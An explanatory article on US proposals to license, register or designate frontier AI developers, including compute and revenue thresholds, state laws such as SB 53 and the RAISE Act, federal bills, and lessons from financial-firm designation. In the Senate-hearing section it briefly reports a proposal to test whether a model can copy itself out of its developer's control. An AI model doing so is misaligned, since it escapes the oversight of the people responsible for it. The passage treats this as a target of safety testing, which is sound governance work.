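# United States proposals to license or designate the largest frontier AI developers

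## What licensing, registration and designation mean

Since 2023, members of Congress, the Biden and Trump administrations and several state legislatures have proposed rules for the few companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Some proposals would have made it illegal to build or release such a model without government permission. Others would only require the companies to publish their safety plans. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws closer to the second type, and Congress had passed none of the federal bills.

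Much of the argument is an analogy to banking. A very large bank faces closer federal supervision than a small one because its failure could ruin people who never did business with it. Supporters of AI rules make a similar case about a company whose model might help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid.

### Training runs and the companies that can afford them

A frontier AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that scale signals as they pass through the model, and a big model has hundreds of billions of them or more. A training run sets those numbers. Computers feed the model text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model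 further to make it useful and better behaved, but the result is still a file of weights. Anyone who obtains the file and has enough hardware can run the model without the developer's consent.

Training a model takes arithmetic, and lawmakers use the amount of arithmetic as a rough measure of how powerful the model is. They count it in operations, each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Most of the American proposals define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained one or begun to. A chip that sustains a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that much work, while a hundred thousand such chips would need under twelve days. The threshold counts total operations regardless of speed, though policy documents often confuse the two.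 CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a careful comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, mistakenly defines the unit as operations "per second".

A compute threshold is a legal cut-off based on the amount of computation used to train a model. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, by researchers at Georgetown University, gives three reasons for using one. Among models of the same type, more training compute goes with more capability. Officials can define, measure and verify compute fairly easily. A threshold also spares small developers, since the largest training runs already cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars when the paper was written. But compute is only a proxy for danger. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed threshold becomes a less accurate guide to danger over time.

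According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, industry and government have mostly agreed that the top models deserve their own category, a rare point of consensus, though they use different names for it. There is less agreement about whether the law should apply to the model or to the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes should cover large developers, regardless of which models they build or how people use them. Bank regulators similarly supervise the bank as a whole, including its loans.

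### Four tools

It is easiest to tell the legal tools apart by what an authority can do when a company sends it something unsatisfactory.

Under a disclosure rule, a company must publish information or report it to an agency. California's SB 53 is mostly a rule of this kind. It requires the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a written set of procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The state does not approve frameworks in advance and cannot reject one it considers weak, but it can sue over a missing or false statement, or over a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

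Registration requires companies to tell an authority who they are and what they are doing. The authority can punish a company for failing to register, but it cannot refuse a complete filing. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both contain such a duty. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes them as requiring large frontier developers to keep current filings on their ownership and business with state agencies. Registration is valuable because a government can hardly inspect the developers of large models if it does not know who they are.

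A license is permission that an authority may refuse, condition or withdraw, and without which an activity is illegal. In the United States, for example, nobody may run a commercial nuclear reactor without one. Under disclosure rules, the government must show, usually afterwards, that a company broke a rule, whereas under licensing the company must satisfy an official before it starts and cannot proceed if the official does nothing. Licensing therefore appeals to people who fear an irreversible accident and alarms people who fear delay. OpenAI was once a supporter and, according to CSIS, openly advocated licenses for powerful frontier models in 2023. Some recent federal proposals would instead license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, and let developers operate without permission.

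Designation is a decision by an authority that a named company is important enough to carry extra duties and supervision. A size test written into a statute instead covers every company above a threshold, without an official having to decide on each one. The state AI laws use size tests. European law uses both, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold if it poses a systemic risk. Size tests are predictable but crude. Designation can cover a dangerous company that falls below the threshold, provided that an agency is willing to name the company and defend the choice in court. The United States has tried designating a group of large, unwilling companies once, and the attempt went badly.

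### Designation in finance, 2010 to 2018

In the 2008 financial crisis, trouble at the insurer AIG and the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers spread far beyond their customers. None of them was legally a bank, and *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?* (Labonte and Webel, 2018) notes that such firms generally faced no effective safety regulation covering the whole company. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of the heads of the federal financial regulators, led by the Treasury Secretary. Under the U.S. Code's *Council authority* provisions, two-thirds of the voting members, including the Secretary, may place a nonbank under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United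 States".

*Designation and De-designation of Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (Braun, 2019) describes the three stages of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's reviews. The Council first selected firms that had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other thresholds, such as those for debt or derivatives. It then studied these firms using public and regulatory data, without telling them. In the third stage, it told a firm that it was under review, collected information from it and gave it the right to a hearing. The Council notified MetLife, an insurer, in July 2013. MetLife's representatives met the Council's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages, and the Council voted 9–1 to designate the company in December 2014.

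Designation brings heavier obligations. The U.S. Code directs the Federal Reserve to set standards for capital, liquidity and risk management, to cap a designated firm's exposure to any single counterparty, and to require a plan for winding the firm up in an orderly way if it fails. If the plan stays inadequate, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation may jointly restrict the firm's growth or operations, and after two more years may order it to sell parts of itself. Separate provisions allow the Federal Reserve to demand reports under oath, send in examiners, and enforce its demands much as it would against a bank's parent company.

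The Council used this authority four times. It designated AIG and GE Capital (the lending arm of General Electric) on July 8, 2013, Prudential on September 19, 2013, and MetLife on December 18, 2014, according to the law firm Dechert's note *And Then There Was One* (2017).

The Council removed GE Capital's designation in 2016 because the company had halved its assets and given up its dependence on short-term borrowing. It removed AIG's in 2017, but that case is weaker evidence that designation changed anything, because AIG had done most of its restructuring before the Council designated it.

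MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington threw out the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, on grounds that matter for any future regulator of AI companies. She found that the Council had departed from its own published guidance without admitting it. The guidance called for assessing how vulnerable a firm was to distress, but the Council assumed that MetLife was in distress and considered what would follow. She also held that the Council had acted unreasonably in refusing to weigh what designation would cost MetLife. The Council had counted the benefits of Federal Reserve standards for insurers that had not yet been written. The government appealed, then dropped the case in January 2018 under the Trump administration.

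That left Prudential, which had done nothing to shrink. *The Last SIFI* (Kress, 2018) uses the Council's own figures to show that Prudential's assets had grown 17 percent since 2013 and its derivatives 37 percent. The Council still ended the company's designation in October 2018, reasoning that earlier Council members had overestimated how many customers would cash in their policies during a panic. It also noted that Prudential had reduced its borrowing relative to its capital and its exposure to the largest banks. Kress considers the decision illegal as well as unwise and thinks Prudential had bet on a change of administration. The election does seem to have influenced the decision more than Prudential's finances did.

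The Financial Stability Oversight Council has designated no nonbank since. Its March 2026 proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), would have it address risky activities across the industry first, and designate a firm only if that failed and the expected benefits justified the costs. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026) reported that this would make Federal Reserve supervision of nonbanks "all but impossible".

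Congress would have to pass a new law before the Council could designate an AI company. Dodd-Frank covers only firms that draw at least 85 percent of their revenue from financial activities or hold at least 85 percent of their assets in them.

### Five questions for the AI proposals

The financial model is still useful as a measure of how heavy a proposed rule really is. It breaks down into five questions.

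1. Does the rule single out the largest firms?
2. Does it add duties that other firms do not have?
3. Does it create a continuing supervisor, a body that watches the company year after year?
4. Does that supervisor get inside access, as the Federal Reserve does with its examiners and sworn reports?
5. Can the supervisor order changes or a halt?

The power to license and continuing access to a company need not go together. An agency might exercise great power once, by deciding whether to license a model, and never look at the company again. Another might have continuing access but no power to act on what it finds. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes supervisors who cannot threaten punishment as "mere well-informed spectators to a catastrophic failure", and cites a suggestion that they should be able to block, delay, modify or reverse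 the release of a frontier model.

The supervisor does not have to be a government agency either. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like Finra, the industry-funded regulator of brokerage firms. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes Finra as drawing its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release. Within days of his proposal, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the White House was reviewing a similar plan developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also chairs the council that wants to designate fewer financial firms.

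In one respect, the banking comparison makes the AI proposals look more workable than they are. A bank examiner can measure capital and compare it with a required minimum. Nobody has an equally good measure of how close a model is to causing a disaster, so a supervisor of AI companies would have to rely far more on judgment, and the Council struggled to defend its judgments in court.

### The main proposals, 2023 to December 2026

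CSIS reviewed state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding had failed and the more modest had become law. Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote about it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says three states have enacted frontier safety statutes.

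| Date | Proposal | Main tool | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Blumenthal–Hawley Senate framework | License | Never became law |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | Reports to the government on large training runs | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| April 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran and King Senate framework | Registration and license | Never became law |
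| 2024 | California SB 1047 | Safety protocols and a shutdown capability | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Preemption (federal law displacing state law) | Senate removed it, 99–1, in July 2025 |
| September 2025 | California SB 53 | Disclosure | Law |
| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Mandatory federal testing before release | Not enacted |
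| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Disclosure and registration | Law |
| December 2025 | Executive order on a national AI policy framework (Trump) | Lawsuits against state AI laws | Issued |
| 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure, registration and outside audits | Law |
| June 2026 | Executive order on early access to frontier models (Trump) | Voluntary federal testing | Issued |
| June 2026 | Export control directive on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Order restricting access | Models returned on July 1, 2026 |
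| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Disclosure and licensed auditors | Discussion draft; not enacted |
| July 2026 | Finra-style AI watchdog | Industry-funded supervisor | White House was reviewing it in July |
| 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Tiered duties, with a top tier for the very largest developers | Not enacted |

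## How the proposals decide who counts as a large developer

Nearly all of the American proposals use a threshold of 10^26 operations, but they differ on what else makes a developer large. California first used the cost of the training run and later the company's revenue. The FRONTIER Act in Congress combines revenue with spending on AI. A bill from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia uses no such figures and instead considers what a model can do. A company can therefore be large by one measure but not by another. One plausible example is a rich laboratory that sells nothing, which would fall outside the upper tiers of both California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

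### What 10^26 operations costs

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act word the compute test almost identically. Under SB 53, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes computing used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or other material modification. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing to meet the threshold, so a startup that downloads someone else's large model and adjusts it slightly does not qualify.

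The number is easier to judge in dollars. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, manages 40 percent of that in practice (4 × 10^14 useful operations a second), and rents for $2 an hour.

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

Both inputs are assumptions, and the estimate is proportional to the price. It is about $69 million at $1 an hour and about $280 million at $4. It covers only the successful run and excludes salaries, data, experiments and failed runs.

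Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no finding in machine learning ties the threshold of 10^26 training operations to catastrophic risk. Most supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

Better training methods let dangerous models fall below a fixed compute threshold. Cheaper chips cause the opposite error, because more companies can afford to exceed the threshold, including some that are nowhere near the frontier. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, warns clients that SB 53 may later cover developers it doesn't cover today.

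Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. For several years, developers improved models mostly by scaling up pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes this as convenient for regulators because pretraining used scarce chips and energy that officials could track, and because scaling laws, which relate training resources to performance, roughly predicted what a run would produce.

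In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell outside the bill, although it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They also report that the share of training compute used after pretraining had risen from about 1 percent to between 10 and 20 percent by 2025, and that many observers expected it to keep rising.

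SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly fix this by counting reinforcement learning. A model with 6 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and the same amount of reinforcement learning has a total of 1.2 × 10^26, so it qualifies under both, but a rule that counted only pretraining would miss it. No such rule counts the computing a model uses while it answers questions, though extra thinking time also improves performance, or adds up the training of dozens of small models that work together.

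Even the total computing used in training is open to dispute. Developers use models to generate training data for other models, and the laws do not specify whether that computing counts. Training runs also crash and restart from a saved copy, which raises the question of whether to count the repeated computing twice. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states will count differently, so that a model meets the threshold in one state but not in another, and that developers will favor whichever method keeps them just under it.

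### Training cost

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer would estimate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

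Legislators added the $100 million condition because critics feared that falling prices would bring smaller and smaller companies under the bill. On the assumptions above, the condition would have begun to matter once chips rented for less than about $1.44 an hour. At $1 an hour, a developer would have needed roughly 1.4 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. SB 1047 had no separate test of the developer's size, so it covered any company or nonprofit that paid for a big enough training run.

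New York's legislature passed a similar test in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, defined a large developer as anyone who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. Anyone who trained a frontier model from scratch automatically met the spending condition, because the training had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing for the model to count as a frontier model.

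The running total mattered for companies that used distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a bigger one to give it similar abilities. The bill counted a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. A company that made only distilled models at $6 million each would have needed 17 of them to become a large developer. The bill counted only the cost of the final training run, not experiments or failed runs. A buyer who acquired full rights to a model became the large developer in the seller's place.

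Neither cost test survived. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York rewrote its law before it took effect.

### Revenue

SB 53 replaced the training-cost test with a revenue test. It defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The threshold was $100 million until shortly before passage. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators raised it and made many other changes that narrowed the bill to address opposition. Frontier developers below the threshold still have some duties, but only those above it must publish a frontier AI framework.

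New York then copied the test, replacing its original article with one that has the same 10^26 and $500 million figures and no distillation clause (New York State Senate, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the new revenue test as identical to California's. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

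A revenue test is practical because companies already count revenue, auditors already check it, and a company that takes in half a billion dollars a year can afford lawyers and safety staff. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. The test counts income from any source, so a supermarket chain with enough grocery sales qualifies if it trains one frontier model. The test also lags, which matters because AI develops quickly. If a lab's revenue jumps from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027, the lab does not count as a large developer until January 2028.

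The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft in Congress, relied on revenue even more. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft included a revenue threshold in its definitions of both ordinary and large frontier developers, which would presumably exempt labs with little revenue from the law altogether.

### Revenue and spending over three years

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, keeps the 10^26 test and has two tiers above it. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related development spending over the preceding 36 months. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. These figures include a company's affiliates. Licensed auditors assess developers in the top tier.

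The lower revenue threshold averages about $17 million a year over three years, compared with California's $500 million, so the spending threshold mostly determines which developers are covered. At the price estimated above, $1 billion would pay for about seven training runs of 10^26 operations, and $10 billion for about 70. The bill requires the totals to be recalculated on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing lab would enter a tier within weeks of crossing its threshold.

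The definition of spending covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company records the costs. A developer therefore cannot reduce its total by recording chips as a long-term asset.

### Four invented companies

Applying both texts to the same companies shows most clearly how the texts differ. Suppose each of these four has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

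| Invented company | Revenue | AI spending, 36 months | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | $20 billion last year, $35 billion over 36 months | $60 billion | Large | Very large |
| Startup | $80 million over 36 months | $1.5 billion | Frontier developer, not large | Large |
| Lab with no revenue | None | $3 billion | Frontier developer, not large | Frontier developer, not large |
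| Conglomerate | $40 billion last year | $800 million | Large | Frontier developer, not large |

The established lab is an easy case under both texts. They give opposite answers on the startup and the conglomerate, and the FRONTIER Act's answers seem more sensible. The startup has spent more than ten times the cost of a 10^26-operation training run and is plainly a serious AI company. The conglomerate has spent about half as much on AI as the startup and counts as large in California only because of its other businesses.

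Neither text puts the lab with no revenue in the large tier, although it has spent twice as much as the startup. Before the switch to revenue, SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have given it the same duties as the other developers, provided that its biggest run cost more than $100 million. Under SB 53 the lab must still report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But it has to publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to outsiders. If it uses its models only internally, it has nothing to publish, even though it already shows the public less than the others do.

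If a rich parent company controlled the lab, the parent's revenue would count under SB 53, whose definition of an affiliate covers direct and indirect control, and this could change whether the lab qualifies as a large developer. The FRONTIER Act's definition refers only to control "through an intermediary", so read literally it leaves out a parent that owns the lab directly, which looks like a drafting error. An independent lab funded by investors has no such parent, because an investor without control is not an affiliate.

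Congress could close the gap by putting developers in the large tier if they meet either condition, instead of requiring both. The drawback is that any frontier developer with $50 million in revenue over three years would then count as large, however little it spent.

Few estimates exist of how many companies meet these tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms building frontier systems at five to ten in mid-2025, though they were not estimating how many any one statute would cover. Orrick expected SB 53 to reach only the largest developers for the time being. The FRONTIER Act's top tier is probably smaller still, given its $10 billion spending threshold. A better count should come from New York, where the new office that runs the RAISE Act must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed with it, but the list will leave out labs without revenue.

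### Capability

Senator Warner introduced a package of AI bills on July 21, 2026, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). One of them, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), covers a model, or a system that combines several, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. It has no compute, revenue or spending test. The provider must give the National Security Agency access to a covered model at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a law firm's analysis.

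The bill would cover a lab with no revenue, though the lab's duty would start only when it puts a model on the market. A small company with an unusually dangerous model would have the same duty as Google. The bill would also cover teams of small models, which a compute threshold misses.

The drawback is uncertainty about who is covered. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board in the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its members would come from several federal agencies and from outside government, including experts who work for AI developers. The Board would design technical evaluations to determine which capabilities count as seriously risky. Until it did, developers would have only the bill's wording to guide them, and "could be modified" might cover a great many models. The deadlines add to the uncertainty, because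 the standards agency must open a registry of frontier models within 90 days of enactment, while the Board need not hold its first meeting until day 120. A provider may contest the need to register a model, and many might do so at first.

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that tests of this kind will also tempt companies to avoid investigating dangerous properties that would trigger regulation, even though the public depends on those companies for most of what it knows about the risks. Warner's bill reduces this problem by having a government board write the evaluations, but does not eliminate it, because before release the developer still knows far more about its model than any official does.

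### Regulating the company instead of the model

Thresholds based on revenue and spending apply to a company as a whole, while the threshold of 10^26 operations applies to a single model. In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that lawmakers should rely much more on characteristics of the company. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.

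Besides criticizing compute thresholds, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of the worst failures at an AI developer would not involve any particular model. A foreign government might steal an idea for a better training method, an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor models, or the company might quietly abolish an internal safety committee. A rule that applies only to a model's properties would not cover any of these cases. They also describe a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that does. Each may be tolerable alone, and the risk comes from one company running both.

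They argue that a frontier model is more like a bank account than a pill, because its safety depends on its developer continuously monitoring for new attacks and misuse. Drug regulators can approve pills one product at a time because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank account can become unsafe overnight if the bank fails.

A law that requires a report for every new model also needs a definition of "new", which is hard to write because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and modify old models. A law aimed at the company can instead require a report at regular intervals and before any major decision, whether or not the developer calls a model new.

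Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Because the wording has no revenue condition, a lab with no revenue that had spent a total of $3 billion would qualify if its spending was weighted toward recent years, as a growing lab's would be.

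Both authors acknowledge that a company might split its research among subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold, but they reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat firms under common control as one, and that such a trick would be obvious in so small a field. They worry more that dangerous capabilities may spread until companies well behind the frontier can build models that help with a biological weapon. A test based on spending would miss those companies. The authors answer that the largest developers would still need special rules in that case, but admit that they have no very good answer for everyone else. The California Legislature also acknowledges in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

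Spending is also harder to measure than the paper suggests. The same chips train models at night and serve customers during the day, so someone must decide how much of a $5 billion data center is "attributable to" development. This replaces a technical dispute with an accounting one, which is probably easier to settle because governments have long experience auditing accounts and very little auditing training runs.

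Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, is more skeptical of regulating frontier development in any form. He argues that a verification problem makes enforcement fundamentally different from what it was for earlier dual-use (civilian and military) technologies. If he is right, the problem affects every test in this section. It is more severe abroad, but at least inside the United States it seems less severe for a company test than for a compute test, because a large American company is hard to hide.

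SB 53 combines the two approaches. A model's compute determines whether a developer is covered, the upper tier depends on the company, and many of the duties apply to the company's conduct as a whole, including security and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered such a mixture a sensible intermediate step. Some plans for an industry-run regulator are also organized around companies. One in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, would legally require all frontier developers to follow the regulator's rules.

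### Letting a regulator name the firms

All of these tests except Warner's apply automatically once a company crosses a numerical threshold. The Digital Platform Commission Act, which Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado first introduced in 2022, would instead use designation for technology companies. Bennet reintroduced it with Senator Peter Welch of Vermont on May 18, 2023, two days after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that he supported a new agency for AI. Axios (2023) reported that the new version addressed AI more explicitly. Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023) described a commission with authority over both AI products and online platforms.

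The Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 would have created a five-member federal commission with power to make rules, investigate and impose fines. According to Sen. Michael Bennet's office (2024), the commission could also have designated "systemically important digital platforms", a term similar to one in bank law, for extra oversight, reporting and regulation. It would have tailored its rules to a platform's size and dominance even for companies it had not designated. The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan records no progress after that.

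Such a commission could ignore a conglomerate that was large only on paper, but its reach would depend on the criteria Congress gave it. Bennet's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* gives as an example whether a platform's operations have significant nationwide economic, social or political impacts. That criterion suits Facebook better than a secretive lab with no customers, which has no such impact until something goes wrong. The commission might have had as much trouble reaching that lab as the revenue tests do.

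Naming firms individually is also slow. The MetLife case took 32 months from the Council's first notice to the court's ruling, long enough for an AI developer to train and replace several generations of models. An automatic threshold leaves much less to litigate, which is a good reason for the AI bills to prefer it, provided that someone can correct the threshold when it goes wrong.

### Who can move the thresholds

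| Law or bill | Who can change the test | How |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency, with approval from a new Board of Frontier Models | Resets the compute figures by regulation; the dollar figures follow inflation |
| SB 53 | Legislature | Department of Technology makes recommendations every year from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Legislature | New office in the Department of Financial Services may recommend updates in annual reports from 2028 |
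| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 | Congress, by joint resolution | Energy Secretary proposes a new definition |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Board | Periodically reassesses which capabilities count |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Increases the figures by regulation |

California gave officials less power over who is covered as its proposals became milder. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of that power among the changes made to meet opposition. A yearly report, which legislators may ignore, replaced it. New York's office has broad authority to write rules that implement the RAISE Act, but no express power to change which developers count as large.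 S. 2938 restricts officials further. It defines covered systems by the 10^26 figure, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that a new definition from the Energy Secretary would have no effect unless Congress approved it.

It is fair to argue that legislators should keep the power to set the threshold, because it determines which companies carry the duties, and a company planning a training run wants to know in advance whether it will be one of them. But a legislature that needs two years to pass a frontier AI law is unlikely to revise it every year.

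The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary must consider at least every two years whether an increase is warranted, and any change takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The U.S. House of Representatives text also requires the Under Secretary to choose levels that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude others, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware.

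Those instructions conflict. The Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold if computing gets cheaper and harmless models cross 10^26 operations, but can't bring a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations under the law, even if better algorithms make it as dangerous as today's largest. Raising the revenue threshold can only remove companies from the large tier, so the lab with no revenue would stay out of that tier until Congress amended the statute.

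## Federal licenses proposed in 2023

In 2023 several senators and the head of OpenAI favored requiring companies to get the government's permission before building or releasing the most powerful AI models. Congress did not enact a licensing requirement. Most later proposals dropped the need for permission but kept some other parts of the idea, such as testing, outside audits and incident reports.

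### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would write if they were in charge, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2023). Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a set level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself out of its developer's control, and audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency.

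When Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which models should need a license, Altman answered that a compute threshold would be easiest but that he would prefer a capability test. He suggested covering models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that existing models did not need a licensing agency, and that he had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. When Senator Peter Welch of Vermont compared the idea to licensing a nuclear reactor, Altman called it a great analogy.

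The other two witnesses disagreed about whether a new agency was needed. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, wanted a review like the Food and Drug Administration's. The company would make a safety case, arguing that its product's benefits outweigh its harms, and outside scientists would check it. He also wanted an agency that could recall products after release. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, although she conceded to Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina that some tools might need a license.

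Altman's own enthusiasm faded. By May 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, he was asking senators for regulation that would not slow the industry down.

### From application to withdrawal

The hearing left the licensing procedure vague. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described when a government might license AI and what it might require in return. The July 2023 white paper has 24 contributors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and notes that they do not necessarily agree with every claim in it. Six months later, *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Smith, then a policy analyst at the research organization RAND Corporation, examined how licensing could apply at each stage of a model's life.

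Together with the testimony, these texts describe roughly the following procedure for a company that plans a training run above the threshold.

1. The company applies before training starts. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a license for the data center, and OpenAI would apply for a development license to train a model there.
2. The company shows that it has the required safety programs. These include security against theft of the weights, a register of risks and incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run.
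3. The company tests the model. Training can take months, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest testing saved copies partway through as well as the finished model. The tests cover dangerous abilities and how reliably the model does what its developer intends.
4. Outside experts examine the model, with enough time and access to try what real users might try.
5. The agency decides whether to license the release. It can approve the model, refuse it, or approve it with safeguards, such as further training to make it turn down dangerous requests.
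6. After release, the company monitors how people use the model and repeats the risk assessment when it learns something important. If it stops meeting the standards, the agency can withdraw the license.

A simpler scheme would license only a model's release, much as drug law controls the sale of a medicine. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and its developer may use it internally or give it to hired testers long before then. The lab with no revenue described in the previous section would need a development license, but it would not need a release license if it kept its models to itself.

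Requiring permission at the research stage is less common, but American law does so in some cases. An experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, undergo a security assessment and admit inspectors.

Anderljung and colleagues discuss licensing as one of several ways to make companies follow safety standards, along with voluntary certification and a supervisor that can impose fines. They think licensing is warranted only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and they warn that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers disproportionately. They want governments to begin with safety standards, testing methods and better information about what companies are doing.

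### The Graham–Warren license for dominant platforms

Senator Graham had told the hearing that Congress should create an agency that could issue and revoke licenses. On July 27, 2023, he and Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts introduced a 158-page bill that would create one, but for a different set of companies. *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), from Warren's office, gives Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples.

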